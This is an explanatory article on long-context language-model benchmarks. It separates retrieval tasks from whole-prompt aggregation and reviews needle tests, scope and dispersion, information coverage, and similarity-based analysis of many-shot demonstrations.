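# Separating retrieval from whole-prompt reasoning in long-context benchmarks

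## Two abilities behind one long-context score

A long-context benchmark gives a language model a very long prompt and scores its answers. For example, a prompt might contain 1,000 messages from a shop's customers, followed by one question. The question might be what customer 37 ordered or which complaint was most common.

Customer 37's order is in one message. Delete the other 999 and the answer stays the same. No single message settles the complaint question. Suppose 212 customers complained about late delivery and 205 about broken parts. A model that overlooks just eight of the late-delivery messages will count 204 against 205 and name the wrong complaint. (If 600 customers had complained about late delivery, a random fifty messages would probably do. How much of the prompt a question needs depends on the data as well as on the wording.)

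The question about customer 37 is a *retrieval task*, because the model can answer it from a small part of the prompt once it has found that part. The other 999 messages are *distractors*, text that isn't needed for the answer. The complaint question is an *integration task*, because its answer depends on most or all of the prompt. Specifically, it is an *aggregation* task, because the model has to judge whether each message is a complaint and what it is about, then combine those judgments, in this case by counting.

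People want models to find specific facts in long prompts and to reason over the whole prompt. In *Oolong*, Bertsch and Pratapa (2025) describe summarizing trends across thousands of customer interactions as an important use, but they found that benchmarks at the time mostly tested retrieval. They explain that tasks using the full prompt tend to end in long written answers, which are hard to grade, whereas a program can check a retrieved answer, such as customer 37's order, against a stored string.

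### Tokens, prompts and demonstrations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so 1,000 messages of 400 characters each make a prompt of roughly 114,000 tokens. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the question. The context window is the amount of text the model can draw on at once, including its answer.

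Context windows have grown quickly. GPT-4 had a 128,000-token window in late 2023, and Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for the company's newer models, enough for eight prompts like the customer-message example. Anthropic adds that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a handbook on running and testing open-weight models, treats context length only as an input limit.

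A long prompt can hold *demonstrations* instead of documents. These are worked examples, each an input with its correct output. The model learns the task from them without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Many-shot* in-context learning uses hundreds or thousands of demonstrations that a developer might otherwise have used to train the model. How many fit depends on the task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) reports that a window of 128,000 tokens holds at most 5,386 demonstrations from BANKING77, a collection of short queries to a bank, each with one of 77 labels for what the customer wants. The same window holds at most 220 demonstrations from XLSUM, where each one is a news article with its summary.

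The difference between retrieval and integration also exists when a model learns from demonstrations, though it is less obvious there. To label a new bank query, a model can find the few demonstrations that resemble it and copy their label, or it can use all the demonstrations to work out where one label ends and a neighbouring one begins. Both methods can produce the right label, and a benchmark that checks only whether the label is right then gives them the same score.

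### The needle-in-a-haystack test

In the best-known retrieval test, the tester inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long text on other subjects (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths.

Greg Kamradt made the test famous in 2023. The slides from his runs, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show GPT-4's results with the fact placed at 15 depths in prompts of 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4's recall began to decline in the longer prompts when the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way down. The Claude 2.1 runs used 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Claude's accuracy fell progressively as the prompts grew.

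The recipe caught on because it takes little effort and testers can lengthen the haystack as context windows grow. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) reports that needle tests became a standard benchmark for new long-context models within a year. They were also becoming easy, and several models already scored 99% or more.

They remain in use, and they can still catch a modification that damages retrieval, even when the unmodified model passes easily. *HISA* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation in the attention step of language models, records near-perfect retrieval for the unmodified DeepSeek-V3.2 at every length and position it covers. A cruder shortcut, which selects text in whole blocks, lost noticeable accuracy when the needle was in the middle of the prompt.

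The basic version asks the model to do only a narrow task, though. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a search software company, points out that the question and the needle usually share words, so the model can often find the needle by direct word matching, which ordinary search software can also do.

### Similarity search by words and by meaning

Search software ranks texts by their similarity to a query. Benchmark designers use it, for example, to pick the demonstrations most similar to a test question or to check whether a supposedly hard question can be answered by simple lookup. There are two main ways to measure similarity.

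BM25 goes by shared words. For a query *q* and a text *x* the score is

$$\text{BM25}(q,x)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,x)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,x)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|x|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query. IDF(*t*) is a weight, large for rare words and small for common ones, and *f*(*t*,*x*) is the number of times the word occurs in the text. The ratio |*x*|/avgdl compares the text's length with the average length in the collection, so that a long text scores lower for the same count. The constant *k*₁ sets how quickly the benefit of repetition levels off, and *b* sets how much length matters. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) uses *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4. With those values, in a text of average length, one occurrence of a word adds its IDF weight to the score, two occurrences add 1.31 times that weight,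 and ten add only 1.74 times.

BM25 matches words without access to their meaning, so it gives "My parcel never came" and "The delivery is missing" a score of zero because they have no word in common. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026), which searches the tales for recurring story elements, also notes that searching by words doesn't account for synonyms or rewordings.

Embeddings are the usual remedy. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training brings texts with related meanings close together, so the vectors for the two parcel complaints should be close. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

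*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) uses both measures to choose demonstrations for in-context learning. The two measures can select different demonstrations, and neither is the correct definition of "similar". When Velev compared 33 search methods on seven collections, an embedding model came first on four of them, but a word-based method with learned weights performed comparably with much lower delay. A benchmark report that mentions "the most similar demonstrations" therefore has to name the measure.

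### Many-shot classification as a test of the entire input

By 2024 the weakness of needle tests was well known, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to replace them in *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning*. They also doubted the more realistic alternatives, because a model can answer questions about a long document by reading only one short snippet, and can do well at summarization from the opening sentences.

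LongICLBench tests many-shot classification with a large number of labels. Its six datasets have 28 to 174 labels, and the demonstrations take up about 2,000 to 50,000 tokens. Each prompt contains one to five "rounds", each with one demonstration of every label. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on BANKING77 rose from 73.5% with one round to 84.4% with five. All the models scored at or near zero on the hardest dataset, Discovery, where the task is to choose among 174 words and phrases that can link two sentences.

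Li and colleagues argued that this kind of task requires a model to comprehend "the entire input". This is plausible because only the demonstrations show which labels exist, and the labels are spread over the whole prompt, so a model that skips part of it may miss some of them.

But a model can answer a query correctly without knowing every option, because the correct label is likely to appear beside the demonstrations most similar to the query. The other 76 labels of BANKING77 matter mainly when the most similar demonstrations have different labels. Zou and colleagues later tested a range of many-shot tasks and found that performance on the classification tasks depended mostly on similar examples. This means that a benchmark intended to avoid retrieval largely measured another form of it.

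### What a score is evidence for

This is a problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a score measures the ability it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and use a questionnaire instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest.

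A review of 445 benchmarks, conducted with 29 expert reviewers, found that 61.2% tested a composite of several abilities and that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. The review recommends measuring each component of a composite separately, although it allows that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

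Benchmarks without long prompts can also combine retrieval and reasoning in one score. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam with 14,042 test questions on academic and professional subjects. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 models and concluded that the exam's single score mostly reflects factual retrieval and much less the ability to reason. Retrieval here means recalling facts from training, since there is no long prompt to search. Choosing the top 50 models by overall score for reasoning-heavy work misses about 22% of the models that the science and mathematics questions would have selected.

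Verma's measurements show how much a model's abilities can differ within one long prompt. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three tasks at several prompt lengths, with 30 trials each. The model had to reproduce four strings from fixed positions in the retrieval task, name the most frequent words in the prompt in the counting task, and follow a variable through six linked updates at scattered points in the tracking task.

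| Task (correct answers out of 30) | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 28,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving four strings | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Finding the most common words | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Tracking six linked updates | 30 | 9 | 10 |

At 28,000 tokens the average over the three tasks is 74%. A model that got 22 or 23 right on every task would have the same average, but its reliability on individual tasks would be very different. The table also shows that difficulty doesn't depend only on how much text a task uses. Counting words uses nearly the whole prompt and tracking uses only a handful of statements, yet it was tracking accuracy that collapsed. Goldman and colleagues accordingly describe a task by how much information it needs (its *scope*) and how hard that information is to find (its *dispersion*).

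People can easily draw two wrong conclusions from scores like these. The first is that a model with a high retrieval score understands the whole prompt. Chroma reports that models did so well on needle tests that people came to think long context was largely solved. Qwen3-8B's perfect retrieval at 16,000 tokens doesn't show that it can connect six statements, and is even weaker evidence of how it would handle 1,000 customer messages.

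The opposite error is to read a low integration score as a failure to find things. A model can locate every complaint in the customer messages and still misjudge what some of them are about, or lose count. The tracking result suggests a similar distinction, although tracking is not a whole-prompt task. Qwen3-8B answered all 30 tracking questions correctly at 2,000 tokens, so it could do the task. At 28,000 tokens it still retrieved strings without a mistake, so its tracking errors at that length probably came from something other than plain lookup. This isn't proof, because the strings were easy to spot and the tasks had different generators and scoring rules. The remedy depends on what failed. For failed retrieval, Verma recommends changing the search, the indexing or the construction of the prompt. For failed aggregation or reasoning, the remedies include using a stronger model or breaking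 the task into parts.

The zeros on Discovery are even harder to interpret. One demonstration of each of the 174 labels already fills about 10,000 tokens, so LongICLBench has no short version of the task for comparison. The models may have failed because the prompt was long, or because they could not tell 174 linking phrases apart at any length.

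## Specifying how much of the prompt an answer must depend on

Li and colleagues filled LongICLBench's prompts with demonstrations and expected models to use all of them, but the task did not require this. A designer can avoid this problem by deciding, before collecting any text, how much of the prompt a correct answer must depend on.

### Scope and dispersion

Goldman and colleagues define scope as the minimum amount of information a task requires. They don't specify a unit, so a designer can count tokens, sentences or table cells. By their definition, one of two similar tasks has higher dispersion if its information is more obscured, more sparse (unneeded text separates the pieces) or less redundant (fewer places in the document contain it). Customer 37's order becomes harder to find in all three ways if the customer asks for "the same as last time", the earlier order is 600 messages away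 and no confirmation repeats it.

Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City.

| Question about the article | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| What is the city's estimated population? | One small snippet | Low |
| How many syllables does the article have? | The whole article | Low, if counting syllables is straightforward |
| Did the mayor's election come before or after Hurricane Sandy? | Snippets from at least two places | Higher than for the population |
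| What makes the city prominent in the world? | Large | High |

The syllable question requires every word but no searching, while the mayor question requires little text and some searching. The last question requires a lot of both. It is also the only one of the four that a program can't grade against a stored string, which may be why Goldman and colleagues found so few tasks of this kind in 2024. The tasks that used the entire input were artificial and had low dispersion, such as finding the most common words.

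The paper gives no metric for either property. Goldman and colleagues deliberately kept the definitions informal and call their chart of existing benchmarks an illustration of "subjective judgment". Question answering appears in several regions of that chart because some question sets require one fact and others require several from different places. A designer therefore has to classify the questions themselves rather than rely on the name of the task format.

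In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) used the same kind of judgment to classify their own benchmark, which tests whether search software can find a passage of Danish or Polish law whose relevance depends on a cross-reference. For example, one passage might provide for repaying police costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", and only paragraph 4(1) explains which cases those are. They rated the scope low because a question usually involves one short passage and one cross-reference. They rated the dispersion high because the relevant passages are a small part of a long law, neither is sufficient alone, and no other passage seemed to repeat the information. They qualified their claim that the information is obscure, since simple pattern matching can detect a cross-reference. Readers can check this reasoning, but they can't tell whether dispersion is higher in CRAwLeR than in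 another benchmark with the same rating.

### Information coverage

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, put a number on something close to scope. They cut a prompt **C** into *T* chunks of up to 512 tokens and showed an evaluator model each chunk together with the question **q**. The evaluator *M* returns 1 if the chunk is potentially necessary for the answer and 0 otherwise. Information coverage is the share of chunks that get a 1:

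$$s(\mathbf{C},\mathbf{q})=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}M(\mathbf{c}_j,\mathbf{q})$$

If the evaluator marks 28 of 200 chunks, coverage is 14%. A benchmark's coverage is the average over its questions. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the evaluator because its judgments were more consistent than other models'.

By this measure, most of the text in several long-context benchmarks was unnecessary. Coverage was 9.6% for LooGLE, 14.4% for Loong, 16.5% for InfiniteBench, 35.4% for L-Eval, 41.4% for BAMBOO and 56.1% for ZeroSCROLLS. Loong's coverage can be low even though its questions span several documents, because a question may need only a few lines from each.

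Lee and colleagues built ETHIC to require much more of the prompt, and its coverage is 91.0%. It has 1,986 test questions on books, British parliamentary debates, medical abstracts and court cases. Average prompt length ranges from about 28,500 tokens for the debates to 94,400 for one of the book tasks.

| ETHIC task | What the model has to do | Coverage, by subject | Best result among nine models |
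|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling | List every name, number or legal reference of a given kind | 82.1–93.8% | 69.1% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Summarizing | Summarize each section separately | 91.7–98.1% | 3.1 out of 5 (GPT-4o) |
| Organizing | Put shuffled section summaries back in order | 74.4–87.7% | 54.5% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Attributing | Pick out the abstracts that a review used, or the segments that cite a given case | 82.5–97.5% | 45.1% (Qwen2.5-72B) |

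The scores for recalling and attributing are F1 scores, which penalize both missing and wrong items. The organizing score is the length of the longest series of summaries in the right relative order, as a share of all the summaries. All nine models date from 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

Lee and colleagues also wrote low-coverage questions about the same texts, and GPT-4o mini did consistently better on those. This comparison is useful because it holds the documents constant, but it doesn't control for the length of the answer. A question about one passage usually has a short answer, whereas the recalling task can ask for every character in a novel. Long outputs also led to repetition. About 91% of the word sequences in GPT-4o's recalling answers were repetitions, compared with 28% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate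 the difficulty of reading a long prompt from that of writing a long answer.

### What the coverage figure can get wrong

ETHIC's own results provide a check on its coverage metric. The summarizing task asks for a summary of every section, so its true coverage should be 100%. The evaluator measured 91.7% to 98.1%, which implies that it missed 2% to 8% of the chunks. The error seems larger in the organizing task, where the model has to place a summary of every part of a book but the evaluator marked only 74.4% of the chunks as necessary. A task can therefore use nearly the whole prompt and still have a measured coverage of 75%.

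Such errors occur partly because the evaluator sees each chunk alone. Suppose the question is where the customer who reported a fire lives. One message says that customer 812 had a fire, and another gives customer 812's address. Both messages are essential, but an evaluator that sees only the second has no reason to mark it as essential. Lee and colleagues mention this weakness for questions that connect several facts.

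Coverage can also overstate how much of the prompt an answer depends on, because a chunk can count as necessary without changing the answer. In the recalling task, the answer is a list of a novel's characters without duplicates. Nearly every chunk mentions some character, so nearly every chunk counts as necessary. But if a main character appears in 80 chunks, a model can skip 79 of them and still list that character. It could skip much of the book and miss only minor characters.

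A stricter test is to delete one chunk at a time and see whether the correct answer changes. For counting tasks, this test instead understates how much the answer depends on the prompt. If late delivery leads by 212 complaints to 205, it stays ahead after any one message is removed, so no message would appear to matter. Removing many messages at once makes more sense. If the designer kept a random half of the 1,000 messages, late delivery would still be strictly ahead only about 62% of the time, assuming no third complaint comes close.

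Even that doesn't work for every question. If someone asks whether any customer reported a fire and none did, a model has to check all 1,000 messages to be sure, but the answer stays "no" however many messages the designer deletes. The task description has to specify whether dependence means that the model must check every message or that the answer changes if the model misses some, because a designer needs different evidence for each claim.

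A task can use nearly the whole prompt without requiring a model to combine information from different parts of it. ETHIC's summarizing task does this, because each summary depends on a single section. A developer could split the prompt, run the sections separately and join the results. Such a set of short tasks may still be worth testing, but it shouldn't be labeled whole-prompt reasoning.

### Measuring the evidence in tokens

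Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measured both properties from the exact stretches of text that support an answer. Let *L* be the length of the prompt, *S* the total length of the evidence, and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

$$\text{Scope}=\frac{S}{L},\qquad \text{Dispersion}=\frac{H-S}{L-S}$$

Dispersion is the share of the unneeded text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Suppose an answer depends on messages 101 and 900 out of 1,000 messages of equal length. Measured in messages, *H* is 800 and *S* is 2, so dispersion is 798/998, or 0.80. If the two messages were next to each other, dispersion would be 0. Scope is 0.2% in both cases.

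This formula covers only the sparsity in Goldman and colleagues' definition, so it gives the same value whether the two messages are plain or cryptic. If ten messages throughout the prompt state the same fact and an annotator marks all ten, measured scope and dispersion go up even though the fact is easier to find. For the syllable question, where the whole text is evidence, the fraction is 0/0, so dispersion is undefined.

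Qin and colleagues applied the measures to LURCH, a set of 6,550 questions drawn from 17 existing sources, with natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Although they prioritized tasks that involve comparison, aggregation or several steps of reasoning, the median scope was only 0.66% of the prompt. At the median prompt length of 103,000 tokens, that is about 680 tokens, or roughly a page.

Their selection may have pushed this figure down. Where a source didn't supply its own evidence, they kept a question only if a model could answer it three times out of three from the marked text alone, which probably favours questions with little evidence. Only five questions from ETHIC's organizing and attributing tasks survived all the filters, and Qin and colleagues then dropped them. However, the check shows that the marked text is sufficient, but not that all of it is necessary, so a question's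 measured scope may be larger than the minimal quantity Goldman and colleagues meant.

The unit also makes a large difference. If ten 30-token sentences in a 100,000-token prompt contain all the information needed for the answer, scope in tokens is 0.3%. If each sentence is in a different 512-token chunk, coverage in chunks is about 5%, or about 17 times as much. LURCH's 0.66% and ETHIC's 91.0% are therefore not directly comparable.

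Scope and dispersion helped slightly to predict the scores of four recent models. Qin and colleagues compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles within each task, holding other measured properties fixed. The predicted score was 2.1 percentage points lower for questions with larger scope and 1.1 points lower for those with higher dispersion. The same comparison for prompt length gave a difference of 1.7 points. The pattern varied by model, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing slightly better on questions with larger scope.

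The paper's abstract describes a sharp decline on longer prompts when the evidence is dispersed, but the fitted decline was only 2.0 points for high dispersion and 1.1 for low, again between the 25th and 75th percentiles of length. Half the questions in the collection need less than 0.66% of the prompt, so these figures are weak evidence about what happens when an answer needs half of the prompt or all of it.

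Qin and colleagues added a third measure, reasoning depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that each depend on the previous one. Deciding which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because a model must look up both years and then compare them. Their rules treat a count over many items as a single step, so counting the complaints in 1,000 messages can have the same depth as comparing two films. Depth therefore can't replace scope as a measure.

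### Whether the evidence grows with the document

Adding distractors to a prompt lowers coverage even though the question hasn't changed, and a coverage figure measured at a single length doesn't show this. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of length in seven question-and-answer datasets used to train models on long documents. For each of 6,834 samples, a model searched every chunk of the document for sentences that supported the answer. *Document utilization*, the share of chunks that contain such sentences, averaged 12.1%, and the median answer drew on five separate stretches of text.

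Utilization describes what a particular answer used, whereas information coverage is a judgment about what the question requires. An answer that leaves out half of the relevant passages has low utilization even if the question is broad.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the *evidence-length elasticity* β. If a document has *M* chunks and *E* of them yield evidence, β is the slope of the line

$$\log E = a+\beta\log M$$

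When a document becomes *r* times as long, the line predicts *r*^β times as many evidence chunks. An elasticity β of 1 means that evidence grows in proportion to the document's length, and 0 means that it doesn't grow.

The pooled elasticity estimate was 0.150. If six of a document's 50 chunks yield evidence, utilization is 12%. A document ten times as long would be expected to yield 6 × 10^0.15 ≈ 8.5 evidence chunks out of 500, or 1.7% utilization. Proportional growth would give 60 evidence chunks. Among the seven collections, elasticity ranged from −0.006 for LongMIT, where longer documents brought no more evidence, to 0.341 for LongReward.

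These are training collections, not benchmarks, but several consist of questions that a language model wrote about long documents. A benchmark designer who generates questions the same way could easily get the same result.

A task that needs 5% of the prompt at every length has an elasticity of 1, and so does a task that needs all of it, so a designer should report both coverage and elasticity. The estimate above compares different documents with different questions. When a benchmark can generate the same question at several lengths, its designer can count the necessary items at each length instead of running a regression.

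Chen and colleagues raised average utilization from 10.2% for samples with one question to 51.9% by putting about five questions on the same document into one training sample, each relying on different passages. This may get more out of a document, and models trained on the combined samples did better on long-context benchmarks. But a benchmark that reported the combined figure would overstate how much of the text each answer requires, which is still about a tenth.

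### Constant, linear and quadratic growth

For many tasks, a designer can tell from the question how the work will grow as the prompt gets longer. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) distinguish three cases in *Recursive Language Models*. The amount of information needed stays constant in a needle test and grows linearly in the aggregation tasks of Bertsch and Pratapa. When an answer depends on pairs of entries, the number of items to process grows quadratically.

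The customer messages allow all three kinds of question. Finding what customer 37 ordered takes one message, however long the prompt is. Finding the most common complaint takes one judgment per message. Finding every pair of messages that contradict each other takes one comparison per pair, and *n* messages form *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 messages and 499,500 for 1,000. Ten times as many messages therefore require about 101 times as many comparisons. The complaint and contradiction questions both use all of the text, so scope in tokens is 100% for each and doesn't distinguish them.

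Some questions about pairs can be answered without a quadratic amount of work. To answer "How many pairs of customers live in the same city?", a model can count the customers in each city and calculate the number of pairs from the totals. A designer who wants quadratic growth has to rule out this kind of grouping.

People often describe a model by its *effective context length*, the longest prompt at which it still performs acceptably. A calculation shows why one length can't describe all three cases. Suppose a model performs each step (finding the right message, judging a message or comparing a pair) correctly 99.9% of the time at any prompt length. Suppose also that errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer after *k* steps is then 0.999^*k*.

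| Question | Steps, 100 messages | Chance correct | Steps, 1,000 messages | Chance correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did customer 37 order? | 1 | 99.9% | 1 | 99.9% |
| Which complaint is most common? | 100 | 90.5% | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| Which messages contradict each other? | 4,950 | 0.7% | 499,500 | practically 0% |

If acceptable performance means 90% correct, this model can answer the first question at any length, the second with up to 105 messages, and the third with up to 15. At about 114 tokens per message, the last two limits are roughly 12,000 and 1,700 tokens. The model is equally reliable at every step, so the limits differ only because the questions require different numbers of steps.

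Real models can do better or worse than this calculation predicts. Counting errors can cancel out, and it takes many of them to reverse a lead of 200 complaints. But steps tend to become less reliable as the prompt grows. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs substantially reduced models' ability to reason even when they could still retrieve the relevant evidence. A task can therefore get harder with length even if the evidence it requires stays constant, as the tracking task in Verma's tests did.

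Lengthening prompts in two ways can help separate how much of a performance decline comes from extra distractors and how much from having more relevant information to process. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (2024), which asks database-style questions about large amounts of text, kept the amount of relevant information fixed in one version. In the other, it kept the density fixed, so relevant information grew with the prompt. Performance dropped more at fixed density.

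An effective context length also depends on the pass mark. On Verma's counting task, Qwen3-8B has an effective length of at least 28,000 tokens if the pass mark is 90%, but between 16,000 and 28,000 if it is 95%. Verma advises against combining the results for different tasks into one value, and Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that the effective window depends on the task.

### What to write down for each task

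Before collecting data, a designer should write a short specification of each task. For two of the customer questions it could look like this:

| Entry | What did customer 37 order? | Which complaint is most common? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of evidence | One message | One message |
| What the answer depends on | The message with the order | A judgment on every message |
| Scope at 100 and 1,000 messages | 1 and 1 | 100 and 1,000 |
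| Obscurity | Low: the message gives the customer's number and the product | Moderate: customers describe problems in their own words |
| Sparsity | High: all other messages are distractors | None: every message counts |
| Redundancy | None: no other message repeats the order | None: each customer writes once |
| How to combine the evidence | No combination | Classify each message, then count |
| Growth | Constant | Linear |
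| Condition on the data | Exactly one order from customer 37 | The top complaint leads by no more than 1% of the messages |
| Pass mark | 95% correct at each length | 90% correct at each length |

The pass marks here are arbitrary, but choosing them in advance prevents the designer from picking whichever one makes a model look good. The condition on the data is easy to forget, but without it one complaint could lead by so much that a small sample of the messages would answer the question, even with the rest of the right-hand column unchanged.

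## Testing whether similar examples are enough

A designer can tell which customer messages are needed to answer a question by reading them, but can't do the same with demonstrations. None of the demonstrations contains the answer to the test question, and many different selections might teach a model enough to answer it. To learn whether the demonstrations most similar to the question are enough, the designer has to remove some and run the model again.

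Zou and colleagues used this method to sort the tasks in ManyICLBench, their many-shot benchmark. They wanted to separate *similar-sample learning* (SSL) tasks, where a model does well with only the most similar demonstrations, from *all-sample learning* (ASL) tasks, where it must learn from all of them.

### The sample learning ratio

The test compares two ways of removing a tenth of the demonstrations:

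1. Fill a prompt with about 1,000 tokens of demonstrations in random order.
2. For each test question, rank the demonstrations by their BM25 similarity to it.
3. Remove the 10% that are least similar, run the model and record its score.
4. Put them back, remove the 10% that are most similar, and record the score again.
5. Divide the first score by the second.
6. Double the length of the prompt and repeat, up to 64,000 tokens, then average the seven ratios.

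The average is the *sample learning ratio* (SLR):

$$\text{SLR}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{l=1\text{k}}^{64\text{k}}\frac{\text{score}_{\text{least}}^{(l)}}{\text{score}_{\text{most}}^{(l)}}$$

The subscripts refer to the missing demonstrations, so score_least is the score *without* the least similar ones. In the first version of the paper (*Retrieval or Global Context Understanding?*), Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) called the same quantity the retrieval load ratio.

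If a model answers by finding similar demonstrations, its performance drops more when those are missing, and the ratio is above 1. If which tenth is missing makes no difference, the ratio is close to 1. Both prompts lose the same number of demonstrations, so the general benefit of having more of them cancels out.

The scores in this example are made up.

| Score (%) at each prompt length | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | SLR |
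|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling queries, least similar removed | 40 | 48 | 60 | 70 | 78 | 82 | 84 | |
| Labelling queries, most similar removed | 30 | 37 | 48 | 58 | 66 | 71 | 74 | |
| Ratio | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.14 | **1.22** |
| Math problems, least similar removed | 50 | 51 | 52 | 52 | 53 | 52 | 50 | |
| Math problems, most similar removed | 50 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 51 | |
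| Ratio | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | **1.00** |

### Which tasks had high ratios

Zou and colleagues computed the ratio with six models. It was high for BANKING77, CLINC150, TREC50 and the geometric shapes task from BBH, a collection of tasks that were hard for earlier language models. It was lower for DialogRE, but still above 1. The shapes task is also a classification task, because the model has to choose one of ten shape names, although it looks like reasoning. The ratio was close to 1 for the math, science, summarization and other symbolic tasks.

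The final benchmark has five SSL tasks and 11 ASL tasks. It leaves out translation because the models' command of different languages was too uneven. It also leaves out GoEmotions, where the task is to label the emotion in a Reddit comment, because the labels were too subjective.

| Group | Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SSL | BANKING77 | Choose one of 77 labels for a query to a bank |
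| SSL | CLINC150 | Choose one of 150 labels for a user's request |
| SSL | TREC50 | Choose which of 50 kinds of answer a question asks for |
| SSL | DialogRE | Name the relation between two people or things in a TV dialogue |
| SSL | BBH geometric shapes | Name the shape that a list of drawing commands produces |
| ASL | MATH (four tasks) | Solve problems in algebra, geometry, number theory, or counting and probability |
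| ASL | BBH Dyck languages | Close a sequence of brackets correctly |
| ASL | BBH word sorting | Put words in alphabetical order |
| ASL | BBH translation errors | Say which of six kinds of error a translation contains |
| ASL | GPQA, ARC-Challenge | Answer multiple-choice science questions |
| ASL | XLSUM | Summarize a news article |

The ratio alone does not justify the name "all-sample learning", because a model that ignores every demonstration also has a ratio of 1. Zou and colleagues therefore used a second metric, the global context index, to check whether additional demonstrations helped at all.

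### Missing labels and the closest 10%

Missing labels could instead explain the high ratios. A 1,000-token prompt holds only about 42 BANKING77 demonstrations, fewer than the dataset's 77 labels, so removing the four closest may remove the only one with the correct label. The model may then fail because that label no longer appears in the prompt, whether or not the model relies on similar examples.

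To test this, Zou and colleagues replaced the similar demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. They ran Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 models on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and divided the score on the original prompt by the score on the altered one. The classification tasks still had higher ratios, and the other tasks stayed near 1. Replacing demonstrations lowered scores less than removing them did, so missing labels probably explain part of the original effect. This check is less informative for math, since two problems with the same final answer may have nothing else in common.

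They repeated the replacement test on some of the tasks, using sentence embeddings instead of BM25. The classification tasks again stood out, so the pattern doesn't depend on matching words.

These ratios show that losing similar demonstrations hurts more, but not that similar demonstrations are enough. Zou and colleagues tested whether they are enough by keeping only the closest 10% for BANKING77 and CLINC150, with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B. Both models did nearly as well as with the full set, especially in longer prompts, and the scores converged at 64,000 tokens. Deleting only the closest 10% lowered both models' scores at every length.

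The closest 10% of demonstrations is still a lot of text. A 64,000-token prompt holds about 2,700 BANKING77 demonstrations, or 35 per label. The closest 10% is about 270, enough to include every demonstration for nearly eight labels. A model has to tell those labels apart, which is harder than finding the one relevant sentence in a needle-in-a-haystack test.

The reduced prompt is also only a tenth as long, which could make it easier to process. If the other 90% of the demonstrations raised the score by three points and the extra length lowered it by three, the two prompts would get the same score even though the model was learning from every part of the longer one. Padding the reduced prompt to the original length with unrelated text would separate the two effects.

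Zou and colleagues ran the closest-10% experiment on two SSL tasks. They base their claim that ASL tasks offer no such shortcut on the ratio, so a designer who wants to say a task needs all the demonstrations should run the experiment on that task too.

### Restricting attention among demonstrations

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* by changing how the model processes the prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens as they process each new one. Normally the model can draw on all the earlier demonstrations when it processes a new one, which might help it learn the boundaries between labels.

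Bertsch and colleagues divided the demonstrations into blocks. Each demonstration could attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The test question could still attend to every block. If a model needs to relate distant demonstrations to each other, this restriction should greatly reduce its performance.

The restriction reduced performance only slightly. On BANKING77, blocks of 50 demonstrations recovered 95% of the performance of full attention. In another run with 500 demonstrations, accuracy was 77.5% with the restriction and 80.0% without it. Bertsch and colleagues concluded that long prompts help mainly because they give the model more relevant demonstrations to choose from, rather than because it learns a better boundary between the labels.

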